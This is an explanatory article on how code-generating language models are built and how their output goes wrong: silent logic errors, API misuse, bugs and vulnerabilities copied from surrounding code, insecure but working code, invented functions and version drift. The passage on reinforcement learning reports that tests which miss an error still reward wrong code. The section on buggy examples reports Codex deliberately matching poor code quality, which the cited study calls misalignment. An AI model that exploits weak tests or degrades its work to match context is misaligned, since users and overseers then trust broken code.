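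| Candidate | Example test | File after the extra input |
|---|---|---|
| `open_append('f.txt')` | Fails | |
| `open('f.txt', 'r')` | Fails | |
| `open('f.txt', 'w')` | Passes | `new` |
| `open('f.txt', 'a')` | Passes | `oldnew` |
| `Path('f.txt').open('a')` | Passes | `oldnew` |

The last two candidates form the largest group, so the system submits one of them first, even though no test checked that the old text was kept. The method relies on correct programs behaving the same way and wrong ones failing in different ways. If the model had written `'w'` three times, the largest group would have contained the wrong programs.

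AlphaCode's designers assumed that most of its programs would be wrong, and about 99% were. That rate does not apply to everyday requests, such as opening a file, because contest problems are much harder.

### One text instead of two

Codex, which OpenAI published in 2021, has no encoder. It came from GPT-3, a general language model, and Yang and colleagues list 159 GB of Python from GitHub as its training data. A decoder-only model of this kind treats the request and the code as one text and continues it:

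```
# open the file f.txt in append mode
f =
```

The most likely continuation should be `open('f.txt', 'a')`. The text begins with the request, and its probability is again a product over tokens. OpenAI's model powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and most later code models took the same form. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2024) lists StarCoder, Code Llama and CodeGemma among them.

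Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, think that the field moved to decoder-only models mostly because of the success of the GPT models, rather than any particular failure of encoder-decoders. But their experiments suggest some technical reasons. They trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. From a text of 2,048 tokens, the decoder-only models learned to predict practically every token, while the encoder-decoders took the first half as input and learned to predict only the second. For a given amount of computation, the decoder-only models usually predicted text better. Before fine-tuning, they were also much better at tasks given only as an instruction or a few examples, which is how most people use a language model.

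Pretraining by repair also has a drawback, since filling gaps is a rather different job from writing a whole program (*Dr. Boot*, 2025). Researchers later added plain next-token prediction to a version of CodeT5.

Decoder-only models had one obvious weakness for programmers, who often insert code in the middle of a file. A model that works strictly from left to right cannot take account of what comes after the cursor. InCoder, a model that Yang and colleagues describe, solved this by rearranging the training text. The training program cuts out a random stretch, leaves a mark in its place and moves the stretch to the end:

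```
with open('f.txt', ____) as f: f.write(row)     'a'
```

When the model reaches the end, it has seen the code on both sides of the gap. In this line, `f.write` rules out `'r'` but leaves both `'w'` and `'a'` possible. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes this fill-in-the-middle training as one of the two widely used strategies for code models, alongside ordinary left-to-right prediction, so the repair task remained in use after the architecture that had made it popular was replaced.

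### Whether an encoder keeps code closer to the request

An encoder might make code more faithful to the request. It processes the whole request before the decoder writes anything, and each word's vector reflects the words on both sides. In a decoder-only model, a word's vector can reflect only the words before it, so in "append mode" the vector for "append" cannot reflect "mode". Cross-attention also attends only to the request, whereas a decoder-only model's attention divides its weight between the request and the code written so far.

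Google DeepMind has tested both features, though on general language tasks. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) converted Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 models into encoder-decoders by copying the same network into both halves and training further. When they limited each word in the encoder to information from earlier words, the average score after instruction tuning fell from 46.4 to 41.7. The separate channel seems to matter less. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) merged cross-attention with the decoder's self-attention, so that the decoder divided its attention between the request and the output, and the score fell by only about 0.3 points.

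A decoder-only model can process its input in both directions, the more useful of the two encoder-decoder features, without an encoder. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their decoder-only models this way, and it improved them greatly. The encoder-decoders kept an advantage mainly in quality for a given amount of inference compute. The comparison did not include code generation.

The two Gemma projects did include coding tests. These are the percentages of problems solved after the final stage of training:

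| Decoder-only model → encoder-decoder | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B → 2B-2B | 43.3 → 47.6 | 37.8 → 44.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 9B-9B | 65.9 → 72.0 | 59.2 → 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B → T5Gemma 2 1B-1B | 43.9 → 61.6 | 36.0 → 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B → T5Gemma 2 4B-4B | 70.7 → 76.8 | 62.6 → 66.8 |

The encoder-decoder scores higher every time, but it has twice as many parameters ("2B-2B" means an encoder and a decoder of 2 billion each) and has been trained on up to 2 trillion more tokens. It needs about the same compute to run. To check the effect of extra training, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues trained the original Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens. Its average pretraining score rose from 47.9 to 48.6, compared with 49.7 for the encoder-decoder, so extra training could account for more than a third of the gain. They report this check only as an average over all tasks, so it doesn't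 show how much of the gain on code could come from extra training.

The two models in each Gemma 3 pair also differed in their final stage of training. Before that stage, the 4B-4B model scored lower on code than its decoder-only counterpart, with 30.5% against 36.0% on HumanEval and 44.8% against 45.8% on MBPP. After it, the 4B-4B model led by 6.1 points on HumanEval, or ten problems.

Pass rates also mix faithfulness with skill, since a model can fail a test because it ignored part of the request or because it could not solve the problem. *Understanding Defects in Generated Codes by Language Models* (2024) examines defects in code from CodeT5+ and the decoder-only CodeGen, but those two models differ in much besides the encoder. Nobody appears to have compared the two architectures with equal data, size and training and counted how often the code departs from what the user asked. Based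 on the general-language results, I think bidirectional processing of the request probably helps a little.

Encoder-decoders may return through diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens at a time instead of writing strictly left to right. These models need more training computation than ordinary models to reach the same quality. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that splitting a diffusion model into an encoder and a decoder reduced this gap, for example from 5.9 to 4.6 times when the model worked in blocks of eight tokens. This result is about training computation, and nearly all large diffusion models still use a single decoder-only network.

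### The coding systems of late 2026

The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. As agents, they can open a project's files, change them, run the tests and use the results in their next attempt. Their makers publish little about their internal design, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most recent successes are based on decoder models.

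These systems can do far more than write snippets. The evaluator METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still needs to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

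Training has changed too. After next-token prediction, developers can add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole programs and earns a reward when they pass their tests. KC and Morrison give the loss and the estimate of its gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model:

```
loss     = − E[r(ŷ)]
gradient ≈ − r(ŷ) × Σ_t ∇ log p(ŷ_t | ŷ_<t, x)
```

Here ŷ is a program that the model wrote for the request x, and r(ŷ) is its reward, say 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. When a program passes, training makes all of its tokens more probable. This addresses two weaknesses of the early systems, because the reward depends on whether the code works and the model trains on its own output instead of a human's. But wrong code can still earn the reward if the tests miss the error. Suppose the request is to open a file in append mode, and the test starts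 in an empty folder. Then `open('f.txt', 'w')` earns the full reward, and training makes `'w'` more likely the next time someone asks for append mode.

Other causes of plausible mistakes remain because these models still write token by token. An early wrong choice can cause errors in the rest of the program, and a rarely seen parameter is partly a guess unless the agent opens the documentation. Running the code exposes many wrong guesses through error messages the agent can act on, but opening a file with `'w'` instead of `'a'` produces no such message.

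## From 2021: code that runs and does the wrong thing

The code generator that Xu and colleagues tested in 2021 followed Python's grammar, like Yin and Neubig's, and had also trained on official API documentation. One request was to remove the first column of `df`, a table in the Python library pandas. The first line below is the human answer and the second is the generator's:

```
df = df.drop(df.columns[[0]], axis=1)
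df.drop(df.columns[[0]])
```

In both lines, `df.columns[[0]]` gets the label of the first column, and `drop` removes whatever has that label. `drop` searches the rows by default and the columns if `axis=1` is set. Most tables have named columns and numbered rows, so without `axis=1`, pandas looks for a row called, say, "price", finds none and stops with a `KeyError`.

The outcome is different if the file had no headings and pandas numbered the columns as well. Suppose column 0 of this table holds customer numbers, which the user wants to remove before sharing the data:

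| Row | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 102 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 103 | 7 | 4 |

The human-written line produces three rows of two values, without the customer numbers. The generator's line runs without error but removes the row labelled 0, leaving two complete rows that still include customer numbers 102 and 103.

The generator's line contains a second mistake. `drop` returns a new table and leaves the old one unchanged, and the line does not assign the new table to anything, so `df` still has all nine values. A user who notices this and adds `df =` at the front fixes one mistake but lets the other take effect. The program now deletes the first customer, which hardly anyone would notice in a table with 10,000 rows.

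### Kinds of mistake

Each line in this table runs without an error, given suitable files and data. The missing argument and the dropped condition come from Xu and colleagues' examples, with `df =` added to the missing-argument example. The unsuitable function is a simplified case from a study of API misuse described below, and the rest are invented.

| Mistake | Request | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
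| Missing argument | Remove the first column of `df` | `df = df.drop(df.columns[[0]])` | Removes the first row if pandas numbered both rows and columns |
| Wrong default | Load data.csv, which has no headings | `df = pd.read_csv('data.csv')` | Turns the first row of data into headings |
| Swapped order | Copy report.txt to backup.txt | `shutil.copy('backup.txt', 'report.txt')` | Overwrites the report with the old backup |
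| Wrong unit | Wait 500 milliseconds | `time.sleep(500)` | Waits 500 seconds |
| Wrong boundary | Print the numbers from 1 to 10 | `for i in range(1, 10): print(i)` | Stops at 9 |
| Unsuitable function | Find the length of the vector `v` | `np.abs(v)` | Removes the minus signs from its coordinates |
| Dropped condition | Put `text` in lower case and remove punctuation | `re.sub(r'[^\sa-zA-Z0-9]', '', text)` | Removes the punctuation but keeps the capitals |
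| False comment | Remove the column `age` from `df` | `df.drop(columns='age')  # df no longer has ages` | Leaves `df` unchanged |

Tian and colleagues have a category for such cases, "logic deviation", in which the program may run without errors but its result contradicts the instructions. Users would notice some of these mistakes much sooner than others. They would notice a program that pauses for more than eight minutes, but may overlook a missing row or a leftover capital letter.

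A model is more likely to miss part of a request when the request has many parts. Chen and colleagues asked Codex for a function that adds 3 to `y`, subtracts 4 from both `x` and `w`, and returns the product of all four numbers. Codex changed `y` and `x`, left `w` alone, and returned `z * w`. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the function returns 12 instead of 16. The researchers then built requests by chaining simple text operations, such as converting to lower case or reversing the word order. Each additional operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

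An example in the request did not always prevent errors. Another task was to return the longest of several strings, or the first of them in case of a tie, and its description gave `'a'` as the answer for `'a'`, `'b'`, `'c'`. One of Codex's programs sorted the strings by length and returned the last one, which in this example is `'c'`.

Current models handle far longer requests than Codex did, but *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark for the server side of web applications, reports that they still have trouble with validation, authorization and keeping stored data consistent. For example, an online shop can work correctly for honest customers but still accept an order for minus three books (a validation problem) or let any customer cancel anyone's order (an authorization problem).

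### How often models misuse libraries

In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 Python and 3,000 Java library calls from public GitHub files and turned each call into two exercises. In one, the model had to supply the function name, given the code before it and the arguments after it. In the other, the model had to supply the arguments, given everything up to the opening bracket. The first version of the study tested StarCoder-7B, an open model, and GitHub Copilot, collecting 24,000 answers in all. A later version added Qwen2.5-Coder.

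An answer counted as correct if its syntax tree matched the tree of the human code. Two of the researchers, each with more than five years of programming experience, reviewed answers that did not match and sorted them into types. This took 200 hours, and the first version reports 3,892 misuses in function names and 2,560 in arguments. The four types are:

- **Intent misuse:** the function exists but does not suit the purpose. In one Python program that looked for the farthest point, the model chose `np.abs`, which makes each coordinate positive, where the program needed `vx.magnitude`, which gives a vector's length.
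- **Hallucination:** the function or parameter does not exist.
- **Missing item:** the model leaves out an argument or a call that the task needs.
- **Redundancy:** the model adds something unnecessary, such as a call to `initialize()` after `loadNow()`, which has already done the initializing.

These are the shares for Python, in percent of the reviewed answers:

| Type | Copilot, names | Copilot, arguments | Qwen2.5-Coder, names | Qwen2.5-Coder, arguments |
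|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent misuse | 25.0 | 6.0 | 23.6 | 6.5 |
| Hallucination | 33.0 | 25.0 | 29.4 | 23.0 |
| Missing item | 7.7 | 29.0 | 8.1 | 25.4 |
| Redundancy | 7.0 | 12.0 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| Acceptable after all | 27.3 | 28.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 |

The reviewers saw only answers that differed from the human code, so these figures are not overall error rates. Copilot's function names differed in 1,089 of the 3,000 Python cases. If the reviewed answers were typical, about 9% of all its choices were real functions that did not suit the purpose. Its arguments differed in 1,044 cases, and on the same assumption it left something out in about 10% of all calls.

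The figures also do not measure how many of the mistakes would run. The files came without the libraries and settings they needed, so Zhuo and colleagues compared the code as text without running it. If a required argument is missing, Python stops with an error. If the missing argument is optional, like `axis` in `drop`, the function uses its default and gives no warning. The second case is the dangerous one, but the "missing item" row counts both together.

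Zhuo and colleagues also tried to have language models repair the misuses. Their method, Dr.Fix, gives a model the definitions of the four types with two examples of each. The model first looks for a misuse and assigns it to a type, then explains step by step why it is wrong, and finally proposes a correction. For comparison, they gave the same models a plain instruction to find and fix any misuse. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's repairs were identical to the human code:

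| Kind of misuse | Misuses in the sample | Plain instruction | Dr.Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, function names | 170 | 52 | 96 |
| Java, arguments | 148 | 26 | 88 |
| Python, function names | 103 | 31 | 71 |
| Python, arguments | 103 | 11 | 38 |

Some repairs that did not match may have been correct. The results on 100 correct snippets are more telling. With the plain instruction, GPT-4o labeled only 3% of them correct, and the two other models labeled none correct. With Dr.Fix, GPT-4o reached 84%. Asking a chat assistant "is anything wrong with this call?" is much closer to the plain instruction than to Dr.Fix, although assistants have improved greatly since GPT-4o.

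### Bugs that lead to more bugs

Programmers usually add to existing code, which may contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested how such mistakes affected Codex. They wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, with common bugs such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. The code usually still ran. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three example solutions that were either all correct or all buggy.

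Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even though they belonged to other problems. The gap between the two conditions grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code "even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, notes that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code in both conditions, despite the wider gap.

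One explanation is that Codex learned to predict how files on GitHub continue, and a file that starts with sloppy code probably continues with more of it. A larger model is better at picking up such signs. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment rather than incompetence, because the model wrote better code after better examples. They also considered that the bugs might have confused the model because it had seen few like them, but thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub contains a lot of poor code.

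Later experiments put the bug in the very code that the model had to finish. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took half-written HumanEval solutions and reversed one operator in each, for instance by changing a plus to a minus. One function should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. With the reversed operator, it subtracts deposits from the balance:

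```
balance = 0
for op in operations:
    balance -= op
```

A model can still complete this function correctly by checking whether `balance` rises above zero. CodeGen-2B continued it differently, and the finished function reported an overdraft after two deposits. Over the whole test, CodeGen-2B correctly completed 54.9% of the clean beginnings and 3.1% of the altered ones. It did better, at 9.3%, when the altered code was deleted and it started over. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since some altered beginnings have no natural correct ending and the model could not edit what was already there. When Dinh and colleagues had another model rewrite the suspicious line first, the rate rose to 24.9%, still less than half the rate for clean code.

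Models can also reproduce bugs that the prompt does not contain. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs that developers had since fixed in real Java projects. They gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with the buggy and corrected versions. On average, a model produced about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44.44% were identical to the historical bug, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o.

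In one example, a program needs two iterators, one for the object `p1` and one for `p2`. The original programmer wrote `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 did the same. The projects are public, so the models had probably seen the buggy lines in training, and I suspect memorization explains much of the GPT-4o figure. Guo and colleagues also did not run the completions, and judged them only by their similarity to the two known versions.

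All these experiments used models that are now old. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested current coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They focused on vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. They prepared 20 pairs of tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects, and in each task the agent had to fill in a missing piece of code. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. For example, a neighbouring function in one task might check that a position lies inside a block of memory before using it, while the same function in the other task might omit the check.

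With insecure code nearby, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. In a second experiment, agents wrote 96 complete web applications in folders that already contained others, which they did not need for the task. Compared with an empty folder, existing insecure applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by only 3.4 points, while existing secure applications raised it.

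Agents copied more vulnerabilities when told to follow the existing style and fewer when warned about security, but changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain the code, they attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. So the agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaw, as Chen and colleagues had argued about Codex five years earlier.

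Existing vulnerabilities hardly affected the new application's security if they were of a kind that could not occur in it. This does not fit the older explanation so well, because if agents simply matched the general quality of the surrounding code, any sloppiness should have done some harm. Agents seem instead to use similar code as a template, which is normally what a programmer wants.

Coding agents can also inherit their own mistakes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) had agents maintain projects through a series of changes, each building on their earlier work. Two-thirds of the projects carried failed tests into the next task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Agents almost never repaired these inherited failures, and they solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the human developers'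 code. When the earlier tests still passed, agents did no worse starting from agent-written code than from human code.

### Code that works but is not secure

Insecure code can do everything the user asked for. Suppose a web page should greet visitors by the name they enter:

```
return '<p>Hello ' + name + '</p>'
```

For the name Ada, the page shows "Hello Ada", and a test that checks for this passes. But a visitor can enter a small program instead of a name, and the page will include it. If an attacker puts that program into a link, the browser of anyone who follows the link runs it, which may give the attacker access to that person's account. This is called cross-site scripting. Writing `html.escape(name)` prevents it by making the browser display the program as text, and "Hello Ada" looks the same as before.

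*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that such flaws are hard to find with functional tests alone, because the programs are valid and work as intended. Finding them requires attacking the code or inspecting it with attacks in mind.

The most widely quoted figure comes from the company Veracode, whose *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models wrote secure code in an average of 56% of tests, while nearly all of their code compiled. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Rates were 63% for Python and 30% for Java. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a rate of only 15% for cross-site scripting. The overall average was 55% when the tests began, according to Constantin's *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (2026).

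Veracode sells security testing and recommends several of its products in the same announcement, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong. It tested models on tasks where security matters, so the results don't show that 44% of all generated code is vulnerable. The models had no tools or reviewers, and the prompts didn't mention security, which is not how a company would normally use a coding agent. Veracode also reports averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general ones, but doesn't explain how these fit with an overall 56%.

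Independent tests also find a large gap between how often code works and how often it is secure. BaxBench has models write complete web applications, then attacks those that pass the functional tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that the attacks succeed against around half of them. The gap can be much wider in specialized work. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026) tested code that describes computer chips. Of DeepSeek-v4-Pro's designs in the language Verilog, 76.3% passed the functional tests, 15.7% passed the security tests, and 8.2% passed both. With a prompt called "self-think", 41.2% passed both, but the share that passed the functional tests fell to 56.5%.

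Security scores mean little without a check that the code works. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gives the extreme case of a program that does nothing and passes every security test. The method used to find flaws matters at least as much. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a test of Copilot's code in which an automatic scanner found the expected weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people who inspected the code found it in 73.84%.

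None of these figures shows whether people would have done better. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) searched the code added in proposed changes to public software projects for patterns that often indicate a security problem. Such patterns appeared in 2.9% of the changes from five coding agents and 4.6% of the changes from people. Among the agents, the rate ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. These rates are far below Veracode's 44%, partly because most changes to a program give little opportunity for a security flaw. The comparison can't show whether agents and people worked on equally risky code.

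It is less certain that security has stalled than that the gap exists. Sun and colleagues, citing other benchmarks, write that newer generations of models produce fewer vulnerabilities, though still a good number. Both claims could be true, since Veracode averages many models of different sizes and the strongest agents may have improved more than the rest.

### Outages

A failure in live use is harder to attribute than a failed test. Tracing an outage to generated code requires much more information than surveys collect. Investigators need to identify the faulty line, establish that a model wrote it, and find out why reviewers and tests didn't catch it.

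*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, a company that makes debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo asked 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies about their use of AI coding tools, and 81% said that their organization had had an incident or outage linked to these tools in the previous six months. The article doesn't identify any of the incidents.

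"Linked to" could mean, for example, that a model wrote the wrong argument, or that an engineer relied on a model's mistaken explanation of somebody else's bug. The second seems to be common, because 93% of the leaders said a hallucination had led their teams to a wrong diagnosis. The reported results also include no comparison with outages from human-written code, and complex systems failed regularly before anyone used AI to program them.

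The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches live systems before their teams fully understand it. If this is roughly right, many teams would not spot a line like `df.drop(df.columns[[0]])` until somebody noticed that the customer numbers were still in the file.

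## From 2023: functions and parameters that do not exist

In Python, `datetime.timedelta(weeks=3)` makes a length of time of three weeks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, asked six language models for a function that turns phrases such as "3 weeks" into lengths of time. To handle years, the small open model CodeGen wrote:

```
return datetime.timedelta(year=1)
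```

`timedelta` has parameters for weeks, days, hours and smaller units, but none for months or years, whose lengths vary. The human programmer had counted a year as 365 days. CodeGen's line raises a `TypeError`, but only when somebody asks for years, so a test with weeks would not reach it.

### Where the parts come from

Invented calls are usually made mostly of real parts. When a model passes `year` to `datetime.timedelta`, which has no such parameter, the library and the function still exist, and `year` is a real parameter of `datetime.date`. The model can write this call without having seen the whole of it anywhere, because each token only has to be likely after the previous ones, and a unit of time such as `year` usually follows `timedelta(`.

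The verb in `requests.download`, the invented function from the CoNaLa experiment, came from the natural-language request. Other inventions extend a naming pattern. When asked to write a function called `lfu_cache`, which stores results for reuse, CodeGen imported a nonexistent package called `_lfu_cache` and called a function in it. Some modules in Python's standard library do have a faster version whose name starts with an underscore, such as `_json` for `json`. In a project that defined `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`, the model PanGu-α called `generate_default_schema` instead.

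An invented name can also affect the code after it. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues cut off 171 Python programs just after the name of a function from Amazon's cloud services and had three models continue them. Replacing the real name beforehand with an invented one, such as `fetch_item` for `get_item`, lowered the continuations' similarity to the original code by 2 to 4 points out of 100. The effect is small, and similarity is a poor measure of correctness, but the result fits the earlier evidence that models build on their own mistakes.

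### Four kinds of missing call

| Kind | Example | What is real |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | `CompletableFuture.delayedRun(…)` in Java | The class has `delayedExecutor` and `runAsync` |
| Real method on the wrong object | `queue.shutdownNow()` in Java | `shutdownNow` stops a group of worker threads, not a queue |
| Invented parameter | `datetime.timedelta(year=1)` | `datetime.date` has a parameter `year` |
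| Call from another version | `scipy.histogram(x)` | Older versions of the library SciPy had this function |

Both Java examples come from one answer by MiniMax-M3, a 428-billion-parameter model, to a request that Dasu and colleagues designed to be solvable.

Checking code against a list of valid functions and parameters catches many of these mistakes. The name `shutdownNow` is on the list, so to catch `queue.shutdownNow()`, a checker also has to work out what kind of object `queue` is. To catch an outdated call, it has to check which version the user has installed.

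*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) counted such mistakes in 51 Android migrations, in which a model replaces a call to an outdated function with a call to its successor. The prompt named both functions, so the models only had to write the code around the new call. Qwen2.5 32B still got 32 of the 51 wrong, and 26 of its answers contained something that does not exist. Codestral got 36 wrong, and 21 of those contained something that does not exist.

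In one migration, the new function for audio settings needed an object that the program builds in steps. The model called `setStreamType`, a method of an older class, on this object and passed the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist, although `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` does. Across both models, the researchers found 27 invented constants, imports and other free-standing names, and 53 methods that the object did not have. The 53 include both real methods called on the wrong object and methods that no object has.

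Similarity scores did not help detect these inventions. Qwen2.5's answers that contained them had a median CodeBLEU score of 0.844, compared with 0.827 for its other answers.

### What researchers count

Tian and colleagues sort hallucinations by what happens when the code runs, mostly by the type of error message. Zhang and colleagues sort them by what the code conflicts with, which can be the request, general knowledge about programming, or the project that the code belongs to. Tileria and colleagues count only names that the official documentation lacks. Applied to the same mistakes, the three definitions give these results:

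| Mistake | Tian and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Tileria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented function | Naming | Factual knowledge, or project context for a project's own functions | Counts |
| Real method on the wrong object | Naming | Factual knowledge | Counts |
| Invented parameter | Mapping | Factual knowledge | Not listed |
| Function that a newer version removed | Naming | Factual knowledge or project context | Counts if the documentation omits it |
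| Real function that does not suit the purpose | Logic, if the code runs | Factual knowledge | Does not count |
| Code that runs out of memory | Resource | Task requirement | Does not count |
| Code that passes its tests but is insecure | Does not count | Task requirement | Does not count |

The disagreement is widest in the last three rows, where everything the code uses exists. In the first column, Tian and colleagues' scheme oddly groups an invented parameter with an attempt to add a number to a piece of text, because both raise a `TypeError`, but puts an invented function in a different category.

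The results depend as much on the choice of tasks as on the definition. Tian and colleagues used programming exercises, which seldom need an unusual library, and ten of their 17 models never tried to load a nonexistent module. Zhang and colleagues used 230 functions from real Python projects. Of the mistakes they found, 43.53% conflicted with the request, 31.91% with general knowledge and 24.56% with the project. Invented functions and parameters fall mainly into two subtypes, which make up 20.41% and 11.26% of all mistakes. Those subtypes also include real functions used wrongly, so inventions were probably less than a third of the total.

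### Rare functions and their documentation

If models guess names they have rarely seen, they should make up invalid calls more often when a task needs a rare function. Jain and colleagues tested this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each task supplies imports, variables and a comment describing what the next call should do. The model writes the call, and a program checks it against a dummy function that has the same name and parameters as the real one. The call never runs on the actual service, so a call with a wrong value can still pass.

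The researchers then counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used for training. The table gives the percentage of valid calls:

| Model | More than 100 occurrences | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39 | 37.33 | 11.61 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24 | 70.00 | 34.83 |
| GPT-4o | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 |

Better general coding skill helped little with rare functions. GPT-4o solved 90.20% of HumanEval and DeepSeekCoder-33B only 52.45%, but GPT-4o led by less than four percentage points on rare functions. Of the invalid calls GPT-4o made when a rare function was needed, 53% were to functions that do not exist, 34% used the right function with the wrong arguments, and 13% were to a different real function.

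The obvious remedy is to give the model the documentation. In Jain and colleagues' system, the model first writes a draft call. A search program uses the draft to find functions with similar names and adds their documentation to the prompt, and the model then writes the call again. Most of the improvement came from the list of parameters. With a search that always found the right page, the share of StarCoder2-3B's calls that were valid rose from 41.8% to 52.7% when the prompt gave only the function's name, and to 86.8% when it gave the parameters too. The full page raised it to 88.8%, but took 13 times as many tokens as the list.

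Real searches sometimes find the wrong page. To measure the damage, the researchers set theirs to include the right page only half the time. These are GPT-4o's valid calls, in percent:

| Documentation | Frequent functions | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 66.40 |
| Always | 54.63 | 53.33 | 47.94 | 51.45 |
| Only when needed | 94.15 | 82.00 | 55.43 | 74.60 |

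GPT-4o gained 9 points on rare functions but lost 39 on frequent ones, so it did worse overall. It could already write most of the frequent calls unaided, and the irrelevant pages misled it. With StarCoder2-3B, the documentation hurt performance on frequent calls unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

The remedy in the third row is to search the documentation only if the function in the model's first guess is missing from the index of real functions, or if any token in the function's name had a probability below 0.8. For example, the model might give the four words in `list_identity_pool_usage`, a real Amazon function, probabilities of 0.97, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.55. The system would then fetch the documentation because 0.55 is below 0.8, even though the average is 0.84. With GPT-4o, the system fetched documentation on 3% of the tasks with frequent functions and 51% of those with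 rare ones.

Checking the index alone was less effective for StarCoder2-3B. It avoided harming calls to frequent functions, but only 36% of calls to rare functions were valid, compared with 46% when the system always searched. An index of names can't be used to detect a first guess that is a real function but the wrong one, or the right function with wrong arguments.

Even with selective search, GPT-4o got nearly half of the rare calls wrong. The test used 2024 models and a deliberately poor search, so a current agent that can open the right page itself should do much better. The open models that Maninger and colleagues tested had a similar problem with web services, inventing about 30% of the addresses they called when they had no help.

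### Calls from another version

A function missing from the user's version of a library may have existed in an older one. Running the code under an older version can help distinguish an outdated call from an invented one. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, a benchmark that runs programs under both an old and a new version and excludes any task where the same program works in both.

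Telling a model that a library has changed is often not enough to get working code. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries made after December 2023, which they assumed was later than the models' training data. One change removed `scipy.histogram` in favour of `numpy.histogram`. The prompt described the change, and the model had to write a short example in the new form. On average, 74.64% of the answers from 11 models adopted the change at least in part, and only 42.55% of those ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, 66.36% ran. Asking the models to reason first or check their own answers added about 11 points.

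Some answers used the old function, but wrong parameters were a larger problem among those that used the new one. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of the failures to run. The models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which are weak by current standards.

Stronger models have trouble with versions too. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, used Qiskit, a Python library for quantum computing that has changed a great deal. Each of their 50 tasks named the version to write for. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed under that version:

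| Model | 0.43 (April 2023) | 1.3 (November 2024) | 2.0 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.0 | 43.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3 | 26.7 | 70.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.7 | 51.3 | 63.3 |

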